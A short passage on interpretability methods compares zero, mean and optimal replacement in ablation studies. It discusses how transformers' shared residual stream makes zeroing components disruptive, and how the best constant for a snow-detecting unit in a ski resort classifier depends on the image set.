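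Language models may be especially sensitive to having components set to zero. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that every component of a transformer adds its output to a shared total that later components read, so setting even an irrelevant component to zero can disturb relevant ones. Vision transformers have the same structure, but VGG16 doesn't, so the percentages for GPT-2 can't be used to correct the ski resort results. Repeating the ski resort ablation with mean and optimal replacement would show how much its results depend on the use of zeros.

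Optimal replacement has its own difficulty, because the best constant depends on the images. If all the images show ski resorts, the best constant for a snow unit would be high, so the classifier would still recognise ski resorts and the unit would look unimportant. If half of the images show other scenes, the same high value would make those scenes look snowy, and the increase in loss would show that the unit helps to distinguish them from ski resorts.
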